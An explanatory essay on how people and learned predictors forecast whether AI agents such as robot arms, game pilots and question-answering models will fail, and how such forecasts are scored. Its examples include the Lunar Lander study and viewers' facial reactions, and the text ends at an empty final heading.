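# Asking people to predict whether an AI agent will fail

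## How failure forecasts are collected and scored

A failure forecast is a judgement, made while an AI agent is still working, about whether it will fail at its task. The agent may be a robot arm, an automated car or a program that books flights on a website. One attempt by an agent at one task is called a run. The forecaster may be a person watching the run or a learned failure predictor, which is a model trained on past runs to estimate the chance that the current one will fail.

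A useful score for failure forecasts has to distinguish an operator who recognizes signs of failure from one who predicts failure every time. *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* (Rogers, Lin and Brown, 2026) reports tests of OpenVLA, a model that turns camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. In one task from a standard test set, a simulated robot arm has 520 time steps to put two moka pots (stovetop coffee makers) on a stove. OpenVLA succeeded in 6 of 50 runs. In the failures that the researchers examined most closely, the arm reached the middle pot and stayed in contact with it but never got it onto the stove. If the gripper is touching a pot and barely moving at step 260, an operator who has seen this stall before will predict failure and probably be right. But an operator who predicts failure every time, without watching, will be right in 44 of the 50 runs.

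Forecasting a failure is different from detecting one or intervening. Detection means recognising a failure that has already begun or happened, such as a pot that has fallen to the floor. Intervention means stopping the agent, correcting it or taking over from it. *Proactive Fault Management*, Salfner's 2010 lecture on computer systems that crash, defines online failure prediction as identifying situations that will probably evolve into a failure. The output can be a yes-or-no decision or a continuous measure of risk. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* includes the response in its definition of "real-time failure detection", which covers automated monitoring that flags anomalies as the agent acts and then halts it or calls a human. Whether a judgement is a forecast also depends on what counts as failure. Rogers and colleagues count a run as failed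 only when the 520 steps run out, so on their definition even a very late judgement about a hopelessly stuck arm is still a forecast.

### Four ways to get a forecast from a person

The most controlled method is to pause the run and ask for a forecast. The experimenter chooses a cutoff, and every forecaster answers the same question after seeing the run up to that point. Researchers who study pilots and drivers have long used such pauses to measure situation awareness, a person's grasp of what is going on and what will happen next. They also use live questions, which are asked while the task continues. *Measuring Situation Awareness* (Moens, Lydon and colleagues, 2026), a review of 14 earlier reviews, reports one count in which live questions harmed performance or raised workload in 6 of 15 studies, while none of 11 studies of pausing found such harm. The evidence is not settled, however,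 because other reviews among the 14 called pausing intrusive.

*Assessing the Situation Awareness of Pilots Engaged in Self Spacing* shows what the harm can look like in a small flight-simulator experiment. Strybel, Vu and colleagues had 13 licensed pilots follow another aircraft towards Dallas Fort Worth airport. In some flights, a question appeared on a cockpit display every two minutes. In others, the simulation stopped twice, the displays went dark and the pilot answered eight questions on paper. Airspeed varied more in the flights with questions during flight, although the pilots' ratings of their own workload did not differ significantly. The two conditions differed both in how often the questions came and in whether the aircraft kept flying, so it's hard to say which mattered.

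When people may postpone answering a live question, they tend to answer in quiet moments, as Moens and colleagues note, so the sample under-represents busy ones. This seems especially bad for failure forecasts, since much of the trouble presumably happens in busy moments. Pausing the task to ask the question avoids this problem, but it works mainly in simulators and with recordings, because a moving car can't be paused. It also doesn't show when the person began to worry, since a "will fail" at step 260 may reflect a doubt that arose at step 90. The pauses also have to come at unpredictable times, because otherwise the pause itself becomes a hint.

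A running rating, which the person keeps up to date with a slider or dial throughout the run, could recover that timing. In *Anytime Trust Rating Dynamics in a Human-Robot Interaction Task* (Dekarske, Bales and colleagues, 2024), 65 students used a slider to rate their trust in a robot arm that was stowing coloured cubes in a simulated space station. One version of the arm's software always put the cube in the right place, and another got it wrong half the time. The students could move the slider whenever they liked, and did so in 556 of the 2,061 grasps they watched. Some moved it early, in anticipation of the outcome, but most waited. In the fitted model, the rate of slider movements rose about sevenfold once the cube was on the rack, and about tenfold in the last grasp of each trial, when no new grasp was about to start. Most of these ratings were therefore reactions to a known result,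 and only the early ones can count as forecasts.

The slider demands little attention because people may ignore it, but this also makes its readings hard to interpret. When the slider stays put, the person may have a steady opinion or may have forgotten about it. Dekarske and colleagues point out that resetting the slider after each grasp would yield more ratings but draw attention away from the robot and to the slider. The ratings may also reflect more than a forecast of failure. Trust in a robot is broader than the chance that a particular grasp fails, and one student moved the slider to see whether it would affect the robot.

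Researchers can also treat an intervention as a forecast instead of asking for one, since a supervisor who takes control presumably expected trouble. This adds no reporting task, but the supervisor must watch continuously and then do the agent's job for a while. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people experienced in remote-controlling robots supervised a simulated robot during training and took over when they judged that it was failing or making too little progress. The human's action was better than the robot's, by a computed reference value, in only 51.8–69.9% of the corrections. That range measures the quality of the corrections rather than the accuracy of the forecasts, since a person can correctly predict that a run will fail and still steer badly. Researchers usually can't know whether the run would have failed, because the takeover prevents them from observing that outcome (statisticians call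 such an outcome censored).

People also take over for different reasons. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) draws on 400 recordings of people using a web agent and describes styles of collaboration that range from passive supervision to active co-piloting. A co-pilot may take the mouse without expecting a failure. When a mistake does prompt a takeover, the takeover comes at least one reaction time later, as *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2026) notes. The same paper reports that researchers usually assume a person who doesn't take over accepts what the agent is doing. This is a strong assumption, because a supervisor who has stopped paying attention also stops intervening. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, warns that fewer interventions don't necessarily mean improvement if failures increase.

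That leaves involuntary reactions, such as a wince, a change in heart rate or a shift of gaze, which a camera or sensor can record continuously without any effort from the person. *The Bystander Affect Detection (BAD) Dataset for Failure Detection in HRI* (2023) describes some viewers whose faces begin to react before a predictable failure, such as when a robot rocks back and forth before falling, and others whose faces show nothing. Bodily signals also track workload and stress as well as awareness of the situation, according to Moens and colleagues, and they often need calibration for each person.

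*ERR@HRI 3.0 Challenge* (Parreira, Spitale and colleagues, 2026) released webcam recordings of 29 people who watched videos that stopped before the outcome and then said whether things would end well or poorly. The competing models had to infer each viewer's answer from the viewer's face, rather than predict the actual outcome. Even a model that did this perfectly would be wrong about the robot whenever the viewer was.

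### Ten runs, scored

Suppose the operator now watches ten runs up to the halfway point and states the probability that each will fail. The numbers below are invented. A probability above 0.5 counts as the forecast "will fail".

| Run | Stated probability of failure | Forecast | Outcome | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | will fail | failed | 0.01 |
| B | 0.8 | will fail | failed | 0.04 |
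| C | 0.7 | will fail | succeeded | 0.49 |
| D | 0.6 | will fail | succeeded | 0.36 |
| E | 0.4 | will succeed | failed | 0.36 |
| F | 0.3 | will succeed | succeeded | 0.09 |
| G | 0.2 | will succeed | succeeded | 0.04 |
| H | 0.2 | will succeed | succeeded | 0.04 |
| I | 0.1 | will succeed | succeeded | 0.01 |
| J | 0.1 | will succeed | succeeded | 0.01 |

Counting the yes-or-no forecasts against the outcomes gives a two-by-two table:

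| | Run failed | Run succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast "will fail" | 2 | 2 |
| Forecast "will succeed" | 1 | 5 |

Three of the ten runs failed, so the base rate, the share of all runs that fail, is 30%. Sensitivity is the share of failing runs that the forecaster said would fail, here 2 of 3, or 67%. Computer scientists, including Salfner, usually call it recall. The false-alarm rate is the share of successful runs that the forecaster said would fail, here 2 of 7, or 29%. Precision is the share of "will fail" forecasts that came true, here 2 of 4, or 50%. It would be lower if failures were rarer, even with the same sensitivity and false-alarm rate.

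Plain accuracy is the share of all forecasts that were right, here 7 of 10. The rule "always say success" is also right in 7 of 10 runs and requires no operator. Any accuracy figure needs this comparison, and where failures are more common than successes, as with the moka pots, the constant guess to beat is "always say fail". *MILE* (2025), a robot-learning paper whose model predicts when a human will intervene, compares its model with a rule that always predicts "no intervention". That rule would be right about 60–70% of the time, because the human participants intervened about 30–40% of the time. In one task from Parreira and colleagues, where about 87% of the test clips showed a failure, the baseline model came close to a constant guess. It mostly answered "failure", so it did very well on the failure clips but almost never identified the others.

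Right-or-wrong scores also depend on which questions are asked. In *How to Measure Human-AI Prediction Accuracy in Explainable AI Systems*, Koujalgi, Anderson and colleagues (2024) discuss floor and ceiling effects in experiments where people predict what an AI will do. Some questions are so easy that most people get them right, and others are so hard that nobody does, so neither kind separates good forecasters from bad ones. For example, a cutoff one second before the crash would make the question so easy that we would learn very little from the high accuracy.

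In the example, though, the operator clearly knows something. The two runs with the highest stated probabilities both failed, and the five with the lowest all succeeded. The cut at 0.5 threw this away. With a cut at 0.75 the operator would have had the same sensitivity and no false alarms, and with a cut at 0.35 would have caught all three failures with the same two false alarms as before. (Picking the cut after seeing the outcomes is cheating, of course. It has to come from earlier runs.)

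AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, doesn't require choosing a cut. The curve plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate as the cut moves across its full range. The area equals the chance that a randomly chosen failing run got a higher risk score than a randomly chosen successful one, with ties counted as half. The example has 3 × 7 = 21 such pairs. Runs A and B each scored higher than all seven successes, and run E scored higher than five, so the AUROC is 19/21, or 0.90. Guessing gives 0.5. The baseline that Parreira and colleagues built to infer viewers' forecasts from their faces reached 0.564. When the runs come from several tasks, a forecaster can get a good AUROC just by recognising which tasks are hard, which is why people compute a within-task AUROC.

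AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If the operator halved every stated probability, the AUROC would stay at 0.90, but no run would cross 0.5 and no alarm would sound. AUROC therefore does not measure calibration, which is the agreement between stated probabilities and how often the event happens. The operator's stated probabilities averaged 0.43 but the failure rate was only 0.30, so the operator overestimated the risk of failure. Most of the excess came from the four runs above 0.5, which had an average forecast of 0.75 although only half of them failed. Ten runs are far too few to establish that a real person overestimates risk, and a calibration estimate generally needs many forecasts at each level of probability.

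The Brier score reflects both the ordering and the calibration. It is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, with failure coded as 1 and success as 0, so lower is better. The last column of the first table sums to 1.45, which gives a Brier score of 0.145. "Always say success", treated as a stated probability of 0, scores 0.30, and stating the base rate of 0.3 every time scores 0.21. The operator therefore beats both constant guesses on this measure, although the operator's yes-or-no accuracy was no better than that of "always say success".

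### Paying for an honest probability

Researchers often pay people for good forecasts, and the payment rule affects what people say. Let $p$ be the probability of failure that the operator privately believes and $q$ the one the operator states. With a payment that falls in proportion to the squared error, the expected penalty is

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2$$
$$= (q-p)^2 + p(1-p).$$

The operator cannot control the second term, and the first is smallest, at zero, when $q = p$, so the best policy is to state the true belief. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule strictly proper if only the honest forecast gives the best expected score.

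Some scoring rules that look sensible reward forecasters for exaggerating. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) considers a forecaster whose pay equals the probability she gave to the weather that occurs. She believes there is a 70% chance of sun, 20% of cloud and 10% of rain. If she reports these probabilities, she earns 0.7² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.54 on average, but if she claims to be certain of sun, she earns 0.70.

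A fixed prize for a correct yes-or-no guess doesn't reward lying, but it reveals much less than a stated probability would. If the prize is one dollar and the operator thinks the chance of failure is $p$, they expect to win $p$ dollars by saying "fail" and $1-p$ by saying "success", so they say "fail" whenever $p$ is above one half. Someone who thinks failure has a 51% chance gives the same answer as someone who is 99% sure. Changing the stakes moves this threshold, but the answer still shows only which side of it the person's estimate is on. In *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability* (2026), for example, people bet before each video on whether a robot would get a water bottle into the trash, and lost $2 whenever they had bet on the robot and it failed. One such bet shows which option looked better at those stakes, but it doesn't provide a probability that can be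 checked for calibration or used in a Brier score.

The honesty result assumes that the operator cares only about the expected payment. A cautious person may move an answer towards 0.5 to avoid a large loss. A supervisor who expects blame for an accident, and whose forecast might stop the machine, has a reason to overstate the risk. Payments of this size are too small to offset that incentive.

### Early enough to matter

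Unlike these measures, lead time accounts for when the forecast arrives. It is the time or number of steps between a forecast and the failure it predicts. Most work on robot arms has measured it back from the end of the run, but Rogers and colleagues object that the run may be lost long before it ends. Suppose the arm knocks a pot out of reach at step 300, the operator says "fail" at step 400, and the run times out at step 520. The warning comes 120 steps before the timeout but 100 steps after the point of no return, the moment after which nothing can prevent the failure. For a software agent, that moment may be a single action, and Partnership on AI lists transferring money, deleting data and sending messages among the irreversible ones.

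Rogers and colleagues located the point of no return by going back to saved states of the simulator and letting the robot's controller continue from each of them several times. They placed the point at the earliest check from which the estimated chance of recovery stayed at or below 10%. They then tested a learned failure predictor that uses the controller's internal activity. Its AUROC was 0.81 over all moments in the held-out runs and 0.71 (95% confidence interval 0.62 to 0.79) before the point of no return, when a warning could still help.

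Forecasts made late in a run look more accurate partly because successful runs finish early. Nearly all the runs still going near step 520 are failures, so always predicting failure is almost impossible to beat. Rogers and colleagues therefore compare their predictor's accuracy at each step with the accuracy of always guessing the more common outcome at that step.

Their alarm thresholds show a trade-off between lead time and the measures from the two-by-two table. When the alarm went off at a predicted failure probability of 0.5, it caught 88% of failures before the point of no return, with a median of 190 steps to spare, but it also went off in 64% of the successful runs. At a threshold of 0.9, the false-alarm rate fell to 14%, but the share of failures caught in time fell to 33% and the median lead time to 70 steps. These lead times probably slightly understate the time a human supervisor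 would have, because the point of no return here is the point past which the robot's own controller almost never recovers. A person who takes the controls after that point may still be able to rescue the run.

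## Students predicting whether a simulated lunar landing will succeed

Kandul, Micheli and colleagues (2023), in *Human control redressed*, tested whether people can predict an AI's failures as well as a human's. They showed students recorded landings from the video game Lunar Lander, stopped each recording before the end and asked whether the landing would succeed. In the game, the player fires a main engine and side engines to land a spaceship between two flags before time runs out.

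Before making any predictions, the 119 students, most of them new to the game, each played 30 unpaid rounds and saw the result after every round. They landed successfully in only 10.5% of these rounds, and most students never did. That seems to be normal for novices. In *Shared Autonomy with IDA* (2024), eight people playing the same game without computer assistance reached the goal in 14% of their attempts.

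The students then made 40 forecasts, 20 for landings by an AI and 20 for landings by a trained human pilot. The AI was a neural network that had learned the game by trial and error. Each landing was cut off at a random point between 50% and 75% of the way through, and the student guessed "success" or "failure". A correct guess earned eight points and a wrong one earned none, whether the student had guessed success or failure. At the end, the experimenters drew one landing from each set of 20 and paid one Swiss franc for each point earned on those two. The students got no feedback between forecasts, so they couldn't use the outcomes to learn either pilot's habits.

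Some students always saw on the screen whether the AI or the human was flying, and the others never did. This tested whether just knowing that the AI was flying changed the students' predictions.

### How accurate the forecasts were

An AI trained on this game usually flies much better than a person. Kandul and colleagues removed that difference, so the AI and human pilots each succeeded in 60% of their recordings. The overall figures in the last column can be calculated from that 60% and the two columns before it.

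| Did students know who was flying? | Pilot | Correct on successful landings | Correct on failed landings | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | AI | 61.6% | 54.2% | 58.6% |
| Yes | Human | 69.8% | 65.9% | 68.2% |
| No | AI | 58.6% | 57.5% | 58.2% |
| No | Human | 65.6% | 66.2% | 65.8% |

Students who knew whether the AI or the human pilot was flying correctly predicted the outcome of the AI's landings about 59% of the time. Always predicting success would have been right 60% of the time. For the human pilot, the students did about eight percentage points better than always predicting success.

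This comparison is a bit unfair to the students. Their accuracy was significantly above 50% for both pilots in both conditions. To get 60% by always predicting success, they would have had to know that successes were more common than failures, and they had little way of finding out. They got no feedback, Kandul and colleagues do not mention telling them the success rate, and their own practice rounds had mostly ended in crashes. None of the students gave the same answer every time.

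The error rates also show that the students had some ability to tell which landings would fail. Those who knew who was flying predicted failure before 54% of the AI's failed landings and 38% of its successful ones, a difference of 16 points. For the human pilot, the rates were 66% and 30%, a difference of 36 points. The students were worse at telling the AI's good landings from its bad ones, but they weren't especially pessimistic or optimistic about the AI, since they predicted failure in about 45% of the recordings for either pilot.

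When students predicted that the AI would fail, it failed about 48% of the time. This is above the base rate of 40% but below half, so students would have earned slightly more by changing all of those forecasts to "success". When they predicted that the human pilot would fail, they were right about 59% of the time.

### Why the AI was harder to predict

The human pilot usually tried to steady the ship over the middle of the screen and then bring it down between the flags. The AI tended to leave the area between the flags first and then slide along the ground into the middle. Nobody had taught it to do this, since it was trained only to land as often as possible. Kandul and colleagues think this unfamiliar style made its landings harder to predict.

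The gap between the pilots was 9.6 points when the students knew who was flying and 7.7 points when they didn't, and telling them had no significant effect on accuracy. This suggests that the students were responding to something in the recordings rather than to a general idea about machines.

But the AI's landings may have been harder to forecast even for someone who knew its style perfectly. If the AI still had to slide into place after the cutoff, the decisive part of its landing may often have come later, whereas a human pilot who was spinning out of control at that point had probably already lost.

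A learned failure predictor could help show whether the clips contained enough information to forecast the outcomes. It could be trained on the AI's past landings and tested on the same clips with the same cutoffs. If it predicted the outcomes well, the students missed information that was there. If it also got about 59%, the clips probably contained little useful information. Nobody appears to have published such a test for this game, but predictors of this general type exist. *SMARLA* (2023), for example, describes one that uses the states and actions of an agent trained by trial and error to estimate the probability of a safety violation before it happens.

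No replication seems to have been published, so the evidence that an AI is harder to predict than a person comes from one AI and one human pilot in one game. An AI with a more conventional landing style might be no harder to predict than a person. The forecasters were also novices who had seen only a few example landings before their own practice. We don't know how useful a correct forecast would have been, because the experiment didn't establish whether the ship could still have been saved at the cutoff.

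It also matters that students lost the same eight points for missing a failure as for raising a false alarm, because the two errors are rarely equally serious in a supervisor's job. Kandul and colleagues expect that supervisors of an AI that seldom fails would concentrate on catching its mistakes. These supervisors might then have higher sensitivity than the students, but they would presumably also raise more false alarms.

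### Skilled players were more confident but no more accurate

After the forecasts, the students estimated how many of the 20 they had got right for each pilot, and earned two more points if they were within one of the true number. On average, their estimates were close for the AI and slightly too low for the human. They gave almost the same estimates for both pilots, not realising that they had predicted the human better. This is worrying because someone who moves from overseeing people to overseeing an AI might not notice that their forecasts had become worse.

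Students who landed more of their practice rounds expected to forecast more accurately, but their accuracy was hardly any higher. In the statistical model that Kandul and colleagues fitted, a student who landed 60% of the practice rounds would expect to get about 2 percentage points more of the forecasts right than a student who landed 50%. The student who landed 50% would expect to be right about 70% of the time, but would be right in about 60% of forecasts about the AI.

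I would not put much weight on that particular figure, because so few students could land the ship at all.

The result is also only a correlation. It doesn't show that learning to fly makes people overconfident, because Kandul and colleagues didn't train some students and leave others untrained.

### Practice at predicting the agent

The students had practised flying, but not forecasting with the answers shown. Earlier experiments on visual question answering, where a model answers questions about pictures, suggest that practising forecasts this way can help a lot. In *It Takes Two to Tango*, Chandrasekaran, Yadav and colleagues (2017) showed 88 people a picture and a question and asked whether the model would answer correctly. People made their forecasts before the model answered, so they had no run to watch.

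People who had no practice got results much like those for the lunar landings. They were right 59.88% of the time, while always predicting success would have been right 61.52% of the time. When successes and failures were given equal weight, people scored 54.24% and always predicting success scored 50%. Unlike the students, these forecasters were too optimistic, and predicted success about 75% of the time. They often expected the model to get counting questions right, although models of that period were bad at counting. People may assume that whatever is easy for a person or an ordinary computer is easy for an AI. One person surveyed for *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024) explained a judgement about a language model with "This question is just math, it should know".

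In a further experiment in *Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?* (Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues, 2018), each person saw one question paired with 100 pictures and predicted for each picture whether the model would answer correctly. Some people learned after each of the first 50 predictions whether the model had been right, and then everyone made 50 more without feedback. People without feedback were right 62.66% of the time, and feedback raised this by 13.09 points, to about 76%. Always predicting success would have scored 58.29%.

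The feedback let people discover patterns in the model's answers. For example, the model often answered "no" to "Is it raining?" whatever the picture showed. Feedback raised people's accuracy at guessing the model's exact answer, out of 1,000 possible ones, from about 21% to 51%. Guessing the model's most common answer to each question would have scored 31%. But people practised on the same question that they were later tested on, which made learning easier.

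The 2017 paper also reports that a visual question answering researcher scored 80% on a shorter version of the task, while a computer-vision researcher from outside that specialty scored 60%. This compares only two people, but it fits the idea that knowing the agent matters more than being good at the task.

However, feedback doesn't always improve predictions. Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, had 124 people predict which of four objects an AI-controlled tank would attack in a simple strategy game. They were predicting the tank's next action, not whether it would fail. People saw what the tank did after each of the 14 predictions, but their accuracy showed no sign of improving. When the tank's choice was counter-intuitive, accuracy was at or below the 25% expected from random guessing. For example, 77% of people were wrong when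 it attacked an enemy fort instead of another tank that threatened a friendly object.

One plausible reason is that 14 varied decisions gave people too few chances to see the same habit twice, whereas the people who predicted the question-answering model had 50 examples of a single question.

Another approach is to tell people about the habits directly. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, revisited a method that finds types of question that a language model often gets wrong and turns them into rules, such as not to use the model for linear equations in one variable. An earlier study found that teaching people these rules didn't help them answer exam questions with a language model's assistance. But someone may correctly expect the model to fail and still not know the answer. Stringham and colleagues instead measured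 whether people could anticipate the model's successes and failures, and found that teaching helped.

Such rules are only useful if the failures follow a pattern that people can remember. On a set of school mathematics problems, Stringham and colleagues looked for skills where a model got at least one in three problems wrong. They found five such skills for GPT-3.5 Turbo, accounting for 37.6% of its errors, but only one for the stronger GPT-4o, accounting for 11.2%. Both models are now old, and if newer models' failures are more scattered, there may be less to teach. People will also have to relearn the rules whenever the model changes.

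### Explanations of the agent's decisions

In the question-answering experiments, showing people how the agent reached its decisions made no significant difference to their forecasts, with or without feedback. Chandrasekaran and colleagues tried bars showing the model's confidence in its top five answers, and two types of map highlighting the parts of the picture that influenced it. While testing the task on themselves, the researchers had noticed that it was easy to see patterns in the explanations that weren't there.

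At least some of the maps contained useful information. A small neural network that predicted the model's failures from the question and the picture was right 65% of the time, and one that used the question and a highlighting map got 73%. Another, which used the model's probabilities for all 1,000 answers, reached 81%. The networks trained on about 81,000 examples and the people on 50, so Chandrasekaran and colleagues warn against treating the figures as a contest between people and machines. The figures still show that more of the failures were predictable than people managed to predict, but nobody has established this for the lunar landings.

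Alufaisan and Marusich (2020), in *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, also found little benefit. Their participants could tell to some extent when an AI's prediction was wrong, and explanations didn't significantly change that. (They had already seen the prediction, so this was closer to failure detection than to forecasting.)

Understanding an agent better in general doesn't guarantee better forecasts either. In the strategy game, Anderson and colleagues gave some people maps of what the tank was paying attention to, some people bars showing the future rewards it expected, some people both, and some people neither. Those who got both described the tank's strategy significantly better at the end than those who got neither. But on three of the 14 decisions, the people with both were the worst at predicting its next move, and the people with neither were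 the best. Those with both seem to have had too much to take in, since they ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined.

Explanations may appear unhelpful partly because of how researchers score the predictions. Koujalgi and colleagues had 86 people predict an AI's next move in a larger version of tic-tac-toe with 36 squares. On the four moves they asked about, 10, 3, 3 and 80 people were right, so three of the questions were too hard and one was too easy to show whether explanations helped. They proposed giving partial credit based on how highly the AI rated the predicted move, so that someone who picked its close second choice would lose very little.

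*Loss in Value*, a 2025 study by Hamid, Dodge and colleagues, used this scoring and found that redesigned explanations both helped and harmed people's predictions. In the study, 69 people made 17 predictions in a game of the same type, and about half saw the redesigned explanations, which included a list of the AI's five best-rated options for its previous move. The two groups differed noticeably on six predictions. People with the list did better on three of them, where the game continued much as before and the old list was a good guide to the next move. They did worse on the other three because the last move had changed the situation and they kept choosing from the list. Right-or-wrong scoring showed a difference on only one of the 17 predictions.

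This suggests that an explanation of a past decision helps when people can apply it to the next one. In one test in *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025), people saw a map on which a team of AI agents had failed a task, along with the conditions the agents hadn't met, and then predicted what would happen on a new map. They answered significantly more questions correctly than people given a baseline explanation. Such conditions are easier to apply to new situations than a list of good moves. Explanations can also mislead people. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (2025), one type of explanation repeatedly led people to mistake a game-playing agent's goal for a different one.

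Language models can explain themselves in ordinary sentences, which are much easier to read than a heat map. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) showed people a model's answer to a yes-or-no question and asked them to predict its answer to an altered version, first without and then with the model's explanation. The explanations made people's predictions more accurate, but how much depended strongly on how the researchers had altered the question. Hong and Roth also had language models make these predictions. Explanations raised a weaker model's accuracy by about 30 percentage points on average, but raised it by only about 15 for a stronger model, which already predicted fairly well without them.

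## Observers guessing how a video clip will end, and the reactions on their faces

The forecasters in the lunar landing and question-answering experiments had to answer a question each time. A robot carrying hot drinks through a crowded office can't keep asking bystanders whether it is about to spill them, but it might be able to detect when they wince. In *Bad Idea, Right?*, Parreira, Lingaraju and colleagues (2024) tested whether a computer can detect from people's faces that they expect a scene to end badly.

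A robot can get a useful warning from a person's face only if the person predicts the outcome correctly, the prediction shows on their face, and a model reads the face correctly. The study tested whether predictions show on faces and whether models can read them, but not whether the predictions were correct.

### Thirty clips without an ending

The researchers recruited 30 people online and showed them 30 videos of robots and humans, most about ten seconds long. Each video built towards an ending that could be good or bad. In one, for example, someone swung on a rope towards a tree branch. Some bad endings were easy to predict and others were surprising.

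Viewers first watched a version of each video that stopped before the outcome. They completed the sentence "You think this situation ends..." with "well" or "poorly", then watched a longer version that showed the ending. The researchers added the endings because they had learned from pilot tests that people needed to see that both good and bad outcomes were possible. Viewers got feedback after every forecast, unlike the students who watched the lunar landings. But each video showed a new situation, so the feedback taught viewers little about any particular robot.

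A webcam filmed the viewers throughout, and 29 of them provided usable recordings. The models' task was to use the last three seconds of footage of a viewer's face before the cutoff to predict whether the viewer would answer "well" or "poorly".

Parreira and colleagues scored the models against the viewers' answers rather than the true endings, which makes the models' accuracy look more useful to a robot than it is. Suppose the viewers were right about 68% of the endings, as Kandul and colleagues' students were about the human pilot's landings when they knew who was flying. Suppose also that a model reads the viewers' answers correctly 60% of the time, which is about the best result in Parreira and colleagues' study. The model then matches the true ending when it reads a correct answer correctly or a wrong answer incorrectly. If the model's errors are unrelated to the viewers', this happens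 in 0.68 × 0.60 + 0.32 × 0.40, or about 54% of cases.

The true figure could be higher, because people may be both more expressive and more often right when the danger is obvious. A viewer's face may also be a better forecast than their answer. In pilot tests, some viewers seemed to reason about which answer was expected. For example, a viewer who sees a person about to jump from a high building may expect a disaster but answer "well" because somebody chose to publish the video. A model that read the viewer's fear correctly would then be marked wrong. The researchers told viewers several times to answer intuitively from what the clip showed, but couldn't check whether they did.

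Training and scoring the models on the true endings, which the longer videos show, could address both problems. *Bad Idea, Right?* doesn't report doing this, or how often the viewers guessed correctly. It also doesn't separate the robot videos from the human ones, so we can't tell whether people react differently when a machine is about to fail.

### What the faces showed

The researchers used a program called OpenFace to measure small facial movements, such as raising the inner eyebrows or tightening the lips. They ignored gaze and head position because these depended too much on where people had put their laptops.

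Of the 17 facial movements that they compared, 12 differed significantly in strength between the two answers, and all 12 were stronger when the viewer expected a bad ending. Some are what one would expect, such as lowering the brow, wrinkling the nose and dropping the jaw. But the 12 also include raising the cheeks and pulling up the corners of the mouth, which people do when they smile. Some viewers smiled or chuckled at the approaching disaster, so a robot that took every smile as approval would make mistakes. (People may laugh less when they are standing next to the robot and it is holding boiling water.)

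The significance tests probably make the differences look more certain than they are. The researchers seem to have treated every video frame as a separate observation, which gave them about 77,000 observations from 29 people. Frames a thirtieth of a second apart are nearly identical, so there is much less independent evidence than that. The strength of each facial movement also varied so widely that the researchers left the standard deviations off their chart.

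The researchers watched the recordings themselves and saw mostly neutral faces before endings that viewers expected to be good. Before endings they expected to be bad, viewers frowned, raised their eyebrows, shook their heads or laughed nervously, and one expression often turned into another. Some people showed only subtle reactions, and some showed none.

Viewers also yawned, sneezed, looked away and put their hands in front of their faces. Their reactions became weaker as the session went on, even though it lasted only about half an hour. The facial reactions of a supervisor who watches a robot all day may therefore be too weak to be useful.

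### How well models could read them

Parreira and colleagues trained four types of neural network and tested each on people who were not in its training data. Three of them (GRU, LSTM and BiLSTM) process a sequence of frames in order. The fourth is similar to a network that other researchers had used to detect robot errors from people's reactions.

They then removed the viewers with no visible reactions, which left 14 of the 29, and repeated the exercise. The table shows both ordinary accuracy and balanced accuracy, which gives the "well" and "poorly" answers equal weight, so always guessing the same answer scores 50%.

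| Network | Accuracy, all 29 viewers | Accuracy, 14 reactive viewers | Balanced accuracy, all 29 | Balanced accuracy, 14 reactive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | 52.7% | 58.3% | 54.4% | 57.4% |
| LSTM | 54.4% | 60.2% | 55.7% | 57.8% |
| BiLSTM | 54.5% | 57.7% | 56.1% | 55.8% |
| Three-layer network | 51.2% | 58.6% | 50.9% | 57.7% |

With all 29 viewers, the networks were barely better than guessing. About 53% of the frames came from clips that the viewer expected to end well, so always answering "well" would have been about as accurate as most of the networks.

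Removing the unreactive viewers raised accuracy by 3 to 7 percentage points. Balanced accuracy rose less for three of the four networks, and the BiLSTM's didn't rise at all. Only the three-layer network improved by about 7 points on both measures, and it had started from almost exactly 50%.

Even these modest results are probably slightly inflated, because the researchers tried many settings for each type of network and chose the best version partly by its score on the test set. Some versions will do well on a particular test set by luck, so this is the same mistake as choosing an alarm threshold after seeing the outcomes.

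But a better model might learn more from the same facial reactions. The three sequence networks appear to have processed only five or ten frames at a time, at most a third of a second. That is too short to capture surprise turning into disgust, or a chuckle turning into a laugh. The researchers also left out the sound because of background noise, although some viewers laughed or spoke. They expect more data would help too, because 29 people can't show the full range of reactions.

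### People whose faces show nothing

Dropping the unreactive viewers is a fair way to test whether forecasts show on expressive faces. It may also be sensible for training a model, since the networks did better with less than half the data. But the 60% figure is not an estimate of how well a warning system would work, because some of the people around a robot would be unreactive too.

The main danger is that a model will learn to treat a neutral face as a sign of safety. This is reasonable for expressive people, who mostly looked neutral when they expected a good ending, but an unreactive person looks just as neutral when expecting a bad one.

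Suppose a model reads the 14 expressive viewers perfectly and takes every blank face to mean that the viewer expects a good ending. It makes no mistakes when tested on those 14 people, but when tested on all 29, it misses about half of the bad endings that people foresee, assuming everyone expects bad endings equally often. A robot using the model has no sign of these misses, because the other 15 viewers look just as calm when they expect a bad ending as when they expect a good one.

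The same problem arises with reactions to failures that have already happened. *The Bystander Affect Detection (BAD) Dataset for Failure Detection in HRI* calls viewers who did not react "false negatives" and says they may not have been watching. A robot would have to tell a calm bystander from one who is looking at a phone.

Watching several people at once would help. If 14 in 29 people are expressive, the chance that at least one of three bystanders is expressive is 1 − (15/29)³, or about 86%. But each additional face also adds yawns and smiles unrelated to the robot, so false alarms would become more common.

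Another remedy, which Parreira and colleagues suggest, is to record some of a person's reactions beforehand and fit the model to that person. The robot could then learn whose blank face is uninformative and ask that person directly or give them a stop button. This could work for a regular supervisor but not for a passerby.

### Testing on strangers

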